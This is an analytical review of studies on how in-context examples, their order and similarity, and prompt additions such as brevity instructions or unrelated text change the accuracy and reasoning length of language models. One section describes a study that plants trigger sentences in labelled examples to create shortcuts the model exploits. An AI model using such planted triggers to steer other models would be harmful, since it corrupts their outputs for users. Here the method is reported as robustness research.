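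The order of the examples matters too. Chung and colleagues used a program to represent each example as a point, with similar examples close together, so that an ordered list traces a path through the points. They measured how sharply the path turns:

total curvature = sum of the angles between each step and the next

A straight path has zero curvature, and each complete reversal adds 180 degrees. In all 16 comparisons using the same examples, the smoother order gave accuracy 0.2 to 7.7 points higher than a deliberately jagged one. These comparisons don't consistently support the reported claim that order matters more as examples are added. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, the smoother order's advantage shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128.

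### Whether long prompts save money

Going from 16 examples to 128 shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning on geometry by 24% while accuracy rose, which is a better sign of efficiency than a shorter answer alone. The model still benefited from its own reasoning. When Chung and colleagues kept the 128 examples but switched off its thinking mode, accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 65.8%.

Saving output tokens this way requires a much longer prompt. At 400 tokens per example, the extra 112 examples add 44,800 input tokens, which cost as much as 8,960 output tokens if output is five times as expensive. A model that writes 8,000 reasoning tokens per problem would save only 1,920 of them at the measured rate. If cached input costs 5% of the normal price, the extra examples cost as much as 448 output tokens on later calls, so those calls would be cheaper overall. Choosing new examples for each question, as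 *From Harm to Help* does, would lose most of the saving from caching.

### What developers advise

DeepSeek advised using no examples and specifying the output format. *From Harm to Help* cites similar advice from OpenAI, whose guide to its reasoning models, as consulted in August 2025, recommended avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. The two recommendations differ slightly, because a prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples, and some examples show only the form of an answer.

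Such advice comes from people who know their models well and can run private tests, but they offer no measurements that others can check, and DeepSeek didn't publish the comparison behind its warning. The advice is also over a year old, and developers have since replaced the models it was written for. It is still a reasonable starting point, and examples are worth adding if they raise accuracy on a sample of the real task under the developer's recommended sampling settings.

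## Tests on problems unlike the examples

Several studies test models on problems that don't match the examples, changing either the problems or the examples while keeping the other fixed. The largest losses were in a 2026 test of sentiment classification, where ordinary, correct examples lowered the accuracy of 11 of 15 models on altered sentences, compared with using no examples. Most of the other studies found only that examples helped less on mismatched problems, or did not measure accuracy without examples.

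### Stacking more blocks than the examples show

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples teach a model a general procedure. It used Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A separate program checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal.

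In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples had stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20.

The researchers wrote three kinds of worked example for these problems. The most general kind spells out the position of every block before and after each move, a method that would work for any planning problem in this format. A narrower kind shows how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks. The narrowest kind covers only problems where the blocks are already on the table. The results table gives accuracy on 261 single-stack problems.

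| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Plain examples, any Blocksworld problem | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Plain examples, single stacks only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Worked examples, any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples, any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
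| Worked examples, single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came close to GPT-4's gain from 3.8% to 59.3%. Their figures don't support this, because the method for all Blocksworld problems brought GPT-4 to 51.3% and, with Claude 3 Opus, worked better than the narrow one.

Another test also supports their claim. They tried each prompt on the full range of problems it was written for, and worked examples made a meaningful difference only in the narrowest range, where the goal was always an alphabetical stack such as A, B, C. There the model could succeed by repeatedly adding the next letter. Repeating that step isn't enough when a problem starts with a tower already built, because the model has to work out which blocks to remove first.

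Accuracy also dropped steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, whichever prompt the model received. GPT-4 solved almost nothing without examples, so on taller stacks the examples helped it less but did not make it worse. A few prompts did lower accuracy below the no-example level. Claude 3 Opus solved 26 of the 261 problems with no examples and 12 with the most general worked examples. That difference alone is probably too large to be chance, but it is the most striking of several such comparisons, which makes chance harder to rule out.

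GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar decline on two of three other tasks, which were joining the last letters of the words in a list and evaluating long arithmetic expressions. On the letter task, worked examples raised accuracy over lists of 1 to 20 words from 10% to 51%, but the benefit faded on long lists, where answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The third task was to track whether a coin is heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone. Accuracy on this task stayed above 90% until the problems involved 31 people, even though the worked examples, taken from earlier research, covered at most four.

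Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns instead of learning procedures. They argue that errors in individual calculations can't explain the decline in arithmetic, because the models they tested correctly answered all 118 single-digit calculations that the expressions could contain. But a model that can add 3 and 5 in isolation may still miscopy a long expression while simplifying it, so this evidence isn't decisive. The coin task also suggests that some simple procedures carry over to longer problems.

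All three models in the table were released by early 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Their accuracy without examples is therefore a poor guide to how current systems would do on the same problems.

### Shortcuts planted in the examples

Examples may also contain a spurious correlation, which a model can use as a shortcut. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such shortcuts. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and the researchers added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every review with a particular label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label.

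Suppose the trigger follows only the positive examples. A model could infer that praise makes a review positive, or that the trigger does.

On film reviews, the largest model, OPT-13B, scored 96.0% with ordinary examples and ordinary test reviews. When both the examples and the test reviews contained the trigger, its accuracy fell to 75.4% with a one-word trigger and 62.3% with a full-sentence trigger. Adding the trigger to only the examples or only the test reviews usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so most of the loss came from the link between trigger and label. When the prompt had eight examples, adding the trigger to just one of them caused a substantial drop.

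The paper also reports that larger models rely more on shortcuts. This holds in several comparisons, but with the sentence trigger on product reviews, OPT-13B lost 35 points, fewer than the 49 to 59 lost by the three smaller OPT models.

Tang and colleagues measured these losses against clean examples, not against a prompt with no examples. Their results show that flawed examples can be much worse than good ones, but not that using examples is worse than leaving them out. They also tested models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, which are far weaker than current ones.

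### Ordinary examples and reversed sentences

Anyone who checked their examples would notice a planted trigger, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports similar losses from examples that are all correctly labelled and contain no trigger. The researchers made small edits to reverse the sentiment of sentences expressing an opinion, then updated the labels. For instance, changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film changes the label from positive to negative.

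They tested 15 models on ordinary and reversed sentences, both without examples and with 32 ordinary examples. These tests give the four accuracies needed to calculate D. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Ordinary sentences, no examples → 32 | Reversed sentences, no examples → 32 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% → 100% | 93.6% → 48.0% | −49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 98.9% | 93.6% → 62.6% | −31.7 |
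| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% → 100% | 81.8% → 80.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% → 99.6% | 71.8% → 90.8% | +18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 100% | 79.1% → 37.3% | −41.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100% → 100% | 72.7% → 41.4% | −31.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 97.3% → 99.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% → 100% | 84.5% → 46.1% | −38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% → 100% | 91.8% → 96.7% | +4.9 |

On the reversed sentences, examples lowered the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, seven of them by more than 30 points. No model lost more than 0.2 points on the ordinary sentences. This matches the brittle guide defined earlier. The models could usually interpret the reversed sentences, since Qwen3.5-9B labelled 84.5% of them correctly without examples.

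The test doesn't show the efficiency gain in the suspected trade-off, because the examples couldn't shorten the answers. Every answer was a single token, "positive" or "negative", with or without examples, so the 32 examples only made the prompt longer.

This format rules out parse failures, but it also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning. The researchers also switched off Qwen3.5's thinking mode where they could. A model that wrote out its reasoning might well account for the word "can't", so reasoning models in normal use may not show the same losses.

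Model size can't fully explain whether examples help or hurt. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models improved with examples, but Qwen2.5-32B lost 42 points while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gained 19.

The test is also narrow. All the accuracies without examples are multiples of 1/110, so there were probably only 110 test sentences of each kind. With ordinary examples, six models scored between 45% and 48% on the reversed test sentences, which suggests they shared a systematic mistake, such as giving nearly every sentence the same label. The losses are too large to be sampling error, but they may depend on a particular kind of edit.

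### Changing the examples instead

In the same study, replacing 8 of the 32 ordinary examples with reversed ones raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on reversed sentences from 37.3% to 85.2%, which is above its score without examples. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at 100%. The Bayesian account predicts this kind of recovery.

Other models needed more reversed examples or didn't recover. Qwen3.5-9B reached 66.2% with 8 reversed examples and 93.9% when all 32 were reversed. Reversed examples lowered the accuracy of the two smallest models in the newer families, Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5-2B. With all 32 reversed, they labelled 28.8% and 15.8% of the reversed sentences correctly, compared with 52.7% and 58.2% without examples. So examples that match the question in form can still lower a model's accuracy.

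Reversed examples could also lower scores on ordinary test sentences. With all 32 examples reversed, Llama-2-7B scored 56.9%, compared with 96.4% without examples, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Newer models lost less. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 100% to 92.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 100% to 99.4%.

As a control, the researchers replaced the example sentences with neutral facts, such as a statement about the sunrise. Llama-2-7B then scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1%. Irrelevant examples therefore explain less than half of the loss, and the rest comes from examples that are correct and on topic.

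Results on logic puzzles were milder. The researchers gave the model eight worked examples, then added irrelevant facts to some or all of them and shuffled the order of their premises. They kept the solutions correct and left the test puzzles unchanged. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.3% without examples, 75.0% with clean ones and 69.7% when all eight were cluttered. The clutter removed about a third of the gain, but the examples still helped.

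Most other models also stayed above their no-example score. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception on the hardest puzzles, where its score fell from 73.3% without examples to 69.7% with cluttered ones. Clean examples also lowered its score, to 71.5%, so the clutter accounts for half of the 3.6-point drop.

In a third test, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to examples of math word problems. With all 16 examples altered, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the more complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the accuracy of the 13B and 70B versions did not fall. The paper gives no scores without examples for this test, so it is unclear whether the altered examples were worse than no examples.

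### A football game with changed rules

In the sentiment test, the examples differed from the test sentences. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses examples and test questions that are alike, but both differ from something familiar. The questions describe a penalty shootout in which two teams take five shots each, and ask who won. One version uses the ordinary rules. In others, a team scores by missing, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot a net into a ball. In every version, the model only has to count and compare.

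The researchers gave 14 models 100 questions under each of seven sets of rules, with no examples and then with three. The examples always followed the same rules as the question, so they should have made the unusual rule clearer. The table compares the ordinary game with the version where misses score.

| Model | Ordinary rules, no examples → 3 | Misses score, no examples → 3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
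| Average of all 14 | 96.4% → 84.6% | 90.7% → 77.8% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% → 98% | 100% → 88% | −10 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra | 100% → 100% | 100% → 94% | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% → 92% | 91% → 74% | −10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% → 97% | 96% → 100% | +7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% → 37% | 48% → 7% | +3 |

Adding examples lowered accuracy in 88 of the 98 combinations of model and rules. On average, though, examples lowered accuracy almost as much under the ordinary rules as under the rules where misses scored. They are therefore more like the bad guide defined earlier, which lowers accuracy on every kind of problem, than like the brittle guide.

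The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-Ultra, fit the brittle pattern better. With examples, R1 fell from 100% on all seven sets of rules to 98% on the ordinary game, its best score, and to an average of about 91% under the six changed sets of rules, where its lowest score was 88%.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions asked with examples were harder. Albright and colleagues drew both the examples and the final question from the half of the questions that models had most often answered incorrectly without examples. The questions asked without examples weren't restricted to that half.

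The choice of questions can explain at most 5.4 points of the 12.8-point drop in accuracy. The average error rate was 5.4% without examples and 18.2% with them. Even if all of a model's errors without examples fell in the harder half of the questions, its error rate there would be only twice its overall rate, so harder questions could have raised the average to about 10.8%. The choice of questions doesn't explain R1's losses, because R1 made no errors on the questions it answered without examples.

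Gemma-2-27B's score of 7% also seems too low to be explained by the model ignoring the new rule and counting goals as usual. Such a model would still get ties right, because teams that tie on hits also tie on misses. If each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, the teams tie in 252 of 1,024 possible games, so the model would score about 25% unless ties were rare among the harder questions. Parse failures are a plausible explanation for the lower score, since the model had to put its answer in curly brackets.

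The form of the examples may have mattered too. The paper describes them as correct question-and-answer pairs without specifying whether the answers included the counting. If the answers gave only the winner, the ordinary models may have copied that form and stopped counting. Albright and colleagues suspect the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt, but say the cause needs more research. They also don't report the length of the models' answers, so the study can't show whether the examples saved tokens.

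### Examples with explanations

Other experiments found that some kinds of examples improve accuracy on shifted problems. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) tested a method that He and colleagues introduced in 2024. In this method, a language model writes a short explanation of why each example has its label, and the prompt includes these explanations. The model that receives the prompt then writes its own explanation before choosing a label.

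Honda and Oka added a version that explains every possible label, including the wrong ones. One of their tasks was to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. For each example, the prompt included an argument for each of the three answers, followed by the correct answer. The model had to do the same for the test question.

Each prompt contained eight examples. Two test sets came from the same source as the examples. Eight others were adversarial, meaning they differed in ways designed to expose weaknesses in a model's judgement. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores.

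| Model | Two familiar sets: plain → explained → every label explained | Eight shifted sets: plain → explained → every label explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% → 86.4% → 84.6% | 72.3% → 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% → 84.0% → 81.7% | 74.4% → 74.3% → 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.1% → 83.8% → 82.8% | 68.7% → 71.4% → 75.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 83.3% → 85.3% → 75.6% | 70.3% → 72.7% → 74.8% |
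| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 66.9% → 69.9% → 70.1% | 58.9% → 61.4% → 62.0% |

Compared with plain examples, examples that explained every label raised average accuracy on the shifted sets for all five models but lowered it on the familiar sets for four. This is the opposite of the suspected trade-off. The model also has to generate more text, because it explains each label instead of just naming it.

Much of the gain came from the model's own reasoning. On the three hardest shifted sets, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with plain examples and 68.2% with one explanation per example. It averaged 68.8% with plain examples followed by "Let's think step by step", so this short instruction worked as well as the explanations.

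Examples that explained every label raised average accuracy to 70.9%. When Honda and Oka instead told GPT-4o to explore the reasons for each label, without showing it how, accuracy was only 68.5%. The examples showed the model how to consider each label, but with only the instruction it often wrote generic steps.

These comparisons did not include a prompt without examples. The plain examples may already have raised or lowered accuracy on the shifted sets, so the study shows how to improve examples but not whether to include them. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1-8B, a distilled version of R1, is a reasoning model.

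In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), examples reportedly also made reasoning models rely less on a misleading feature. Albright and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that longer reasoning can lower accuracy.

### Training on examples of varying similarity

How a model uses examples also depends on its training data. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning (further training) four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, writing database queries or converting requests into a formal notation. The training prompts could include solved examples, and the researchers varied how similar these were to the problem.

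Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to make little use of examples. Even when a test prompt contained a very similar example, they often did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Models trained with the most similar examples used close matches well, but in most of the translation tests they were the weakest of the fine-tuned models when the prompt contained no close match. They were also more likely to copy from an example whether or not it was relevant.

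The researchers' solution was to mix the two kinds. A setting p controls the mixture:

- a share 1 − p of the training prompts contains only random examples
- a share p/2 contains the most similar examples available
- a share p/2 contains one example chosen for its similarity and random ones for the rest

With p = 0.4, these shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The researchers also added a reworded copy of the problem and its answer to some prompts, so that the model would learn to use a near-perfect match. Models trained this way were among the most accurate at every level of similarity, and the results changed little for p between 0.1 and 0.5.

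Malu and colleagues compared these models with ones fine-tuned without examples. They did not compare prompts with and without examples, so their results don't test the trade-off for someone who can change only the prompt. Such a user could still try mixing examples that are more and less similar to the expected questions. The closest evidence that this can work comes from the sentiment test, where 8 reversed examples among 32 were enough to undo the harm for Qwen2.5-32B.

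## Prompts that shorten reasoning

Most of the studies above measured accuracy but not answer length, so they leave the efficiency side of the suspected trade-off largely untested. Experiments on length show that it is easy to make a model write less. In the tests below, asking for a concise answer reduced accuracy very little, but strict length limits often reduced it a lot. Some prompts more than halved the length of the reasoning without asking for brevity.

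The effect of shorter reasoning on accuracy depends on which text is removed. On the tennis-ball problem, a model might write: "Roger has 5 balls. So he starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Let me check: 11 − 6 = 5." The second sentence is redundant, and the last one is a check. Removing the check does no harm here because 11 is correct, but if the model had first written 12, the check would have exposed the error. Counting tokens doesn't show whether the removed text was redundant or a check.

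The value of checking depends on how often the first answer is wrong. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong ones that checking corrects, and f the share of right ones that it spoils:

gain from checking = (1 − a) × c − a × f

Suppose checking corrects 40% of wrong first answers and makes 1% of right ones wrong. If 95% of first answers are right, checking adds about 1 point of accuracy. If only 60% are right, it adds about 15 points. A prompt that suppresses checks could therefore barely change accuracy on an easy test but lower it substantially on a hard one.

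### Instructions to be brief

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho et al., 2025) compared brevity instructions on GSM8K using five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The table gives accuracy and average output tokens for three of the models, and the average relative change for all five.

| Instruction | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Length, all five | Accuracy, all five |
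|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3%, 220 | 84.4%, 301 | 82.8%, 306 | – | – |
| "Be concise" | 78.2%, 168 | 83.8%, 258 | 82.9%, 304 | −11.5% | −0.1% |
| At most 100 words | 71.7%, 130 | 63.8%, 69 | 81.7%, 298 | −32.2% | −10.1% |
| A token budget that the model sets itself | 73.2%, 244 | 22.2%, 30 | 80.2%, 610 | +21.4% | −20.2% |

The 10.1% loss under the 100-word limit is a relative figure, equal to about 8 percentage points. It is an average across models that responded very differently to the limit. Llama wrote about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. Qwen2.5-3B wrote only 69 tokens, far below the limit, and accounts for just over half of the total loss. The two models specialised in mathematics mostly did not follow the limit and lost 1 and 3 points.

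"Be concise" adds only a few input tokens and cut output by 27 tokens on average, so it saves money at any current price. Stronger wording generally lowered accuracy more. The most extreme instruction that Munkhbat and colleagues wrote halved the average length and lowered accuracy by 39%. Under that instruction, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 8 tokens per answer, too few to work through a problem, and got 14.5% right.

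Examples can shorten answers too. With eight short worked examples in the prompt, the models' correct solutions were shorter than the shortest of 256 attempts made without examples. Munkhbat and colleagues collected many solutions from each model, some written with examples in the prompt, and trained the model on its shortest correct solution to each problem. On GSM8K, the trained models wrote 36% less and lost 3% of their accuracy. The 100-word limit removed slightly less text but reduced accuracy by over three times as much, so the amount of text removed can't explain the loss by itself.

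The training may have removed useful checks along with redundant text, because a solution that skipped its check and happened to be right would also have passed the selection. The check was unnecessary in that case, but the model may still need it on other problems.

### Chain of Draft without its examples

Chain of Draft, a prompting method from 2025, uses an instruction and examples to get the model to write a very short note at each step. For the tennis balls, the notes might be "2 × 3 = 6; 5 + 6 = 11". *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of making reasoning more efficient. Its main runs used an instruction with no examples, so they show how Chain of Draft performs without its usual examples. The table gives accuracy and average output tokens on GSM8K.

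| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Chain of Draft, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6%, 293 | 64.8%, 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6%, 279 | 79.2%, 49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.4%, 277 | 86.4%, 56 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.4%, 227 | 1.8%, 139 |
| LLaMA 8B | 78.7%, 272 | 58.5%, 141 |
| LLaMA 70B | 95.7%, 241 | 88.6%, 81 |

The instruction reduced token use by 39% to 84% and lowered accuracy by 7 to 26 points, with the largest models losing the least. Parse failures may account for some of the loss, because the answer had to appear on a line beginning "Final Answer:". LLaMA 1B still wrote 139 tokens per problem, so excessive brevity probably doesn't explain its score of 1.8%. Examples would have shown the models the answer format as well as the style.

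Smaller cuts in output length reduced accuracy much less. TokenSkip, which trains a model on chains of thought with the least useful tokens removed, shortened LLaMA 70B's output by 28% with no change in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's output was 27% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

Huang and colleagues combine accuracy and length in a single score. With their default settings, it is:

E³ = 1 ÷ (w ÷ A + (1 − w) ÷ T)

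Here A is the odds of a correct answer with the method divided by the odds with ordinary chain of thought, T is the number of tokens ordinary chain of thought uses divided by the number the method uses, and w is the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought. A score below 1 means the method is worse overall than ordinary chain of thought. For Chain of Draft on Qwen2.5-7B, A is 0.19, T is 6.4 and w is 0.906, so the score is 0.21.

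Because w is so high, output length barely affects the score. A method that kept the 7B model's accuracy and eliminated nearly all of its output would score only 1.10. The score can also mislead when used to compare models, since LLaMA 1B scores 0.25 with under 2% of its answers correct, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.21 with 65% correct. Reporting accuracy and length separately is more informative.

### Reasoning from a list of facts

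A prompt can also shorten reasoning by reorganising the question. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) had a model list the relevant facts from a word problem, then reason from that list without seeing the original text. For a problem about fruit, the list might contain "Price per apple: $2" and "Price per pear: 1.5 × price per apple", followed by the question.

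The experiments used four Qwen3 reasoning models. The table gives results for the 32B model with lists prepared by GPT-5 mini. The percentages are Pass@5, the share of problems for which at least one of five answers was correct.

| Test | Original question | List of facts |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy word problems) | 97.0%, 1,377 tokens | 95.7%, 429 tokens |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with unusual numbers) | 70.1%, 4,516 | 77.0%, 1,785 |
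| MATH-500 | 99.0%, 4,384 | 99.0%, 2,309 |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0%, 12,343 | 83.3%, 8,964 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7%, 15,137 | 76.7%, 11,143 |

Single-answer accuracy could drop sizeably even if pass@5 scores on MATH-500 stay equal, because pass@5 counts a problem as solved when at least one of five attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is already 99% when p is 60%.

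On the harder AIME problems, scores fell in seven of eight comparisons across the four models and rose in none. Struppek and colleagues caution that the AIME sets are small and that the models may have seen the original wording in training. They also note that these problems are already condensed, so the list has little irrelevant text to remove.

The gain on GSM-Hard deserves some suspicion. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, and she bakes muffins with 4,933,828. Qwen3 14B, given the original text, treated the number as a possible typing error, tried several corrections and answered $16.13 after 6,401 tokens. When it was given the list and told to use only its facts, it still flagged the absurd number but eventually calculated an income of minus $9,867,630, in 2,820 tokens. The benchmark counts the negative answer as correct, although outside a benchmark it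 would be better to question the number.

The list itself also accounts for less of the reduction in tokens than Struppek and colleagues suggest. On MATH-500, Qwen3 14B averaged 4,931 tokens with the original question and an ordinary prompt, and 2,437 with the list and its full instructions. When they instead used a short instruction to use only the facts provided, the model averaged 4,246 tokens on the original question and 3,184 on the list. With the same instruction, then, the list reduced the average by 1,062 tokens, which is 43% of the total reduction of 2,494, and the instructions account for the rest.

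GPT-5 mini labeled each sentence as extraction, reasoning or filler to help identify what had disappeared. The list more than halved the number of reasoning sentences and reduced the filler. But the filler category includes sentences such as "Wait, let me re-read the problem", which may well be the start of a check, so the labels can't show whether the model lost only redundant text.

### Shorter reasoning that nobody asked for

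Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad problems, which shortened reasoning even though the prompt didn't ask for brevity. They also presented each problem alongside a second one in the same message, and as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. The table gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens on IMOAnswerBench. For two problems in one message, the token count is half the total.

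| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 62.4%, 20,165 | 67.0%, 17,404 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 | 67.0%, 6,252 | 52.8%, 5,635 | 71.0%, 7,530 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 | 64.0%, 11,876 | 64.0%, 17,408 | 69.3%, 19,831 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8%, 23,090 | 80.3%, 19,879 | 67.0%, 13,653 | 82.5%, 21,693 |
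| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 | 70.8%, 23,380 | 65.0%, 19,630 | 72.8%, 30,421 |

Accuracy was lower than with the problem alone in all 15 comparisons, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Reasoning was shorter in 14 of them. The reduction in reasoning length is a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less after a Shakespeare text and its accuracy fell 7 points, but when given two problems it wrote 30% less and its accuracy fell 12 points.

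The contrast is sharper on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. When these questions came second in a conversation, Gemini used 74% fewer tokens, the largest reduction in the study, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When they came after Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 21 points. Gemini evidently didn't need most of what it normally wrote on these questions, while gpt-oss-120b left out some of what it needed.

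Text on the same subject as the problems had a similar effect. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b averaged 11,055 tokens and 63.5% accuracy, and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 15,465 tokens and 68.0%. They didn't choose lemmas to help with each problem, so lemmas chosen that way might do better.

Telling the models to think harder didn't solve the problem. One prompt demanded "absolute maximum" effort, with every assumption tested. On problems placed after Shakespeare text, it raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 11,876 tokens to 13,494 but lowered its accuracy from 64.0% to 61.8%. The prompt also lengthened the model's reasoning on problems presented alone, so its reasoning after Shakespeare was still 51% shorter. With the same prompt, Gemma wrote 15% more after Shakespeare and gained 4 points of accuracy, while Qwen wrote slightly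 less and gained 3 points. Neither fully recovered the accuracy it had on problems presented alone.

### Fewer checks after the first answer

Rodionov and colleagues then looked for the missing text by locating the point in each MATH-500 chain of thought where the model first stated a possible answer.

| Model | First answer, problem alone → after Shakespeare | Total length, problem alone → after Shakespeare |
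|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | token 797 → 698 | 3,421 → 2,375 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | token 574 → 516 | 4,689 → 2,545 |
| Gemma 4 31B | token 656 → 638 | 1,929 → 1,227 |

Between 91% and 97% of the reduction in tokens came after the first answer, where a model mostly checks its work. This is better evidence than total length, but two explanations remain. The models may have solved the problem more clearly and needed fewer checks, or the extra text may have suppressed checks they would otherwise have made.

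A second experiment separates these explanations by holding the reasoning fixed. The researchers took nearly finished chains of thought, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The frequency of the word "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop.

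Rodionov and colleagues report the same trend for other models, but their figures for Gemma only partly support it. When given reasoning chains it had written after a Shakespeare play, Gemma stopped in 16.1% of cases whether or not the play was in the prompt. An earlier exchange in the conversation raised this to 32.9%.

Suppressing a check matters only if the check would have improved the answer. To test whether it would have, the researchers appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning the model had written with a Shakespeare play in its prompt, then let the model continue with or without the play.

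| Olympiad accuracy | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still in the prompt | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

A check with the Shakespeare play removed recovered most of Gemma's loss, which suggests that missing checks caused much of it. The same check recovered less than a quarter of Qwen's loss. One late check may not replace the checks a model would have made while reasoning, or the play may have harmed the reasoning in another way. With 400 problems, gains of around a point could also be due to chance.

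Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily contain more useful checks. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on reasoning problems, adding irrelevant text to many of the prompts. Before this training, adding a long unrelated conversation to the prompt shortened the model's reasoning on MATH-500 by 40% and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. After training, the same conversation shortened the reasoning by only 9%, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

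### Rewriting the chain of thought midway

Altering the reasoning itself is another way to find out what checks contribute. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) did this with nine open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 600 mathematics problems, plus science and logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made a change, and let the model continue from there eight separate times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

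The changes included inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. The models usually recovered, often by writing something like "Wait, that's not quite right". Such expressions of doubt normally made up about 15% of sentences and became more common just after an interruption.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, even though it was meant to preserve the content. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far, the new version was more assertive, and only 7% of its sentences expressed doubt. The reasoning model then continued in that style, expressing doubt in 8% of sentences. Robustness remained high, but paraphrasing lowered it more consistently than any other change, including the false facts.

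von Recum and colleagues write that paraphrasing shortened the reasoning by about 60% for most models. Their own figures are more varied. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less, and only three of them were near 60%. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote 238% more and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 331% more, so the average across all nine is an increase of about 28%. Phi-4 also wrote about five times its normal amount after a harmless added step, which suggests that it had trouble resuming any interrupted chain.

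The researchers argue that models lose accuracy after a paraphrase because they lose the doubt that prompts them to correct themselves. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a paraphrase can also drop a useful detail. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to guard against this. Ge and colleagues found fewer reflections after short worked examples, which might have a similar cause, though repetition probably inflated the number of reflections without examples.

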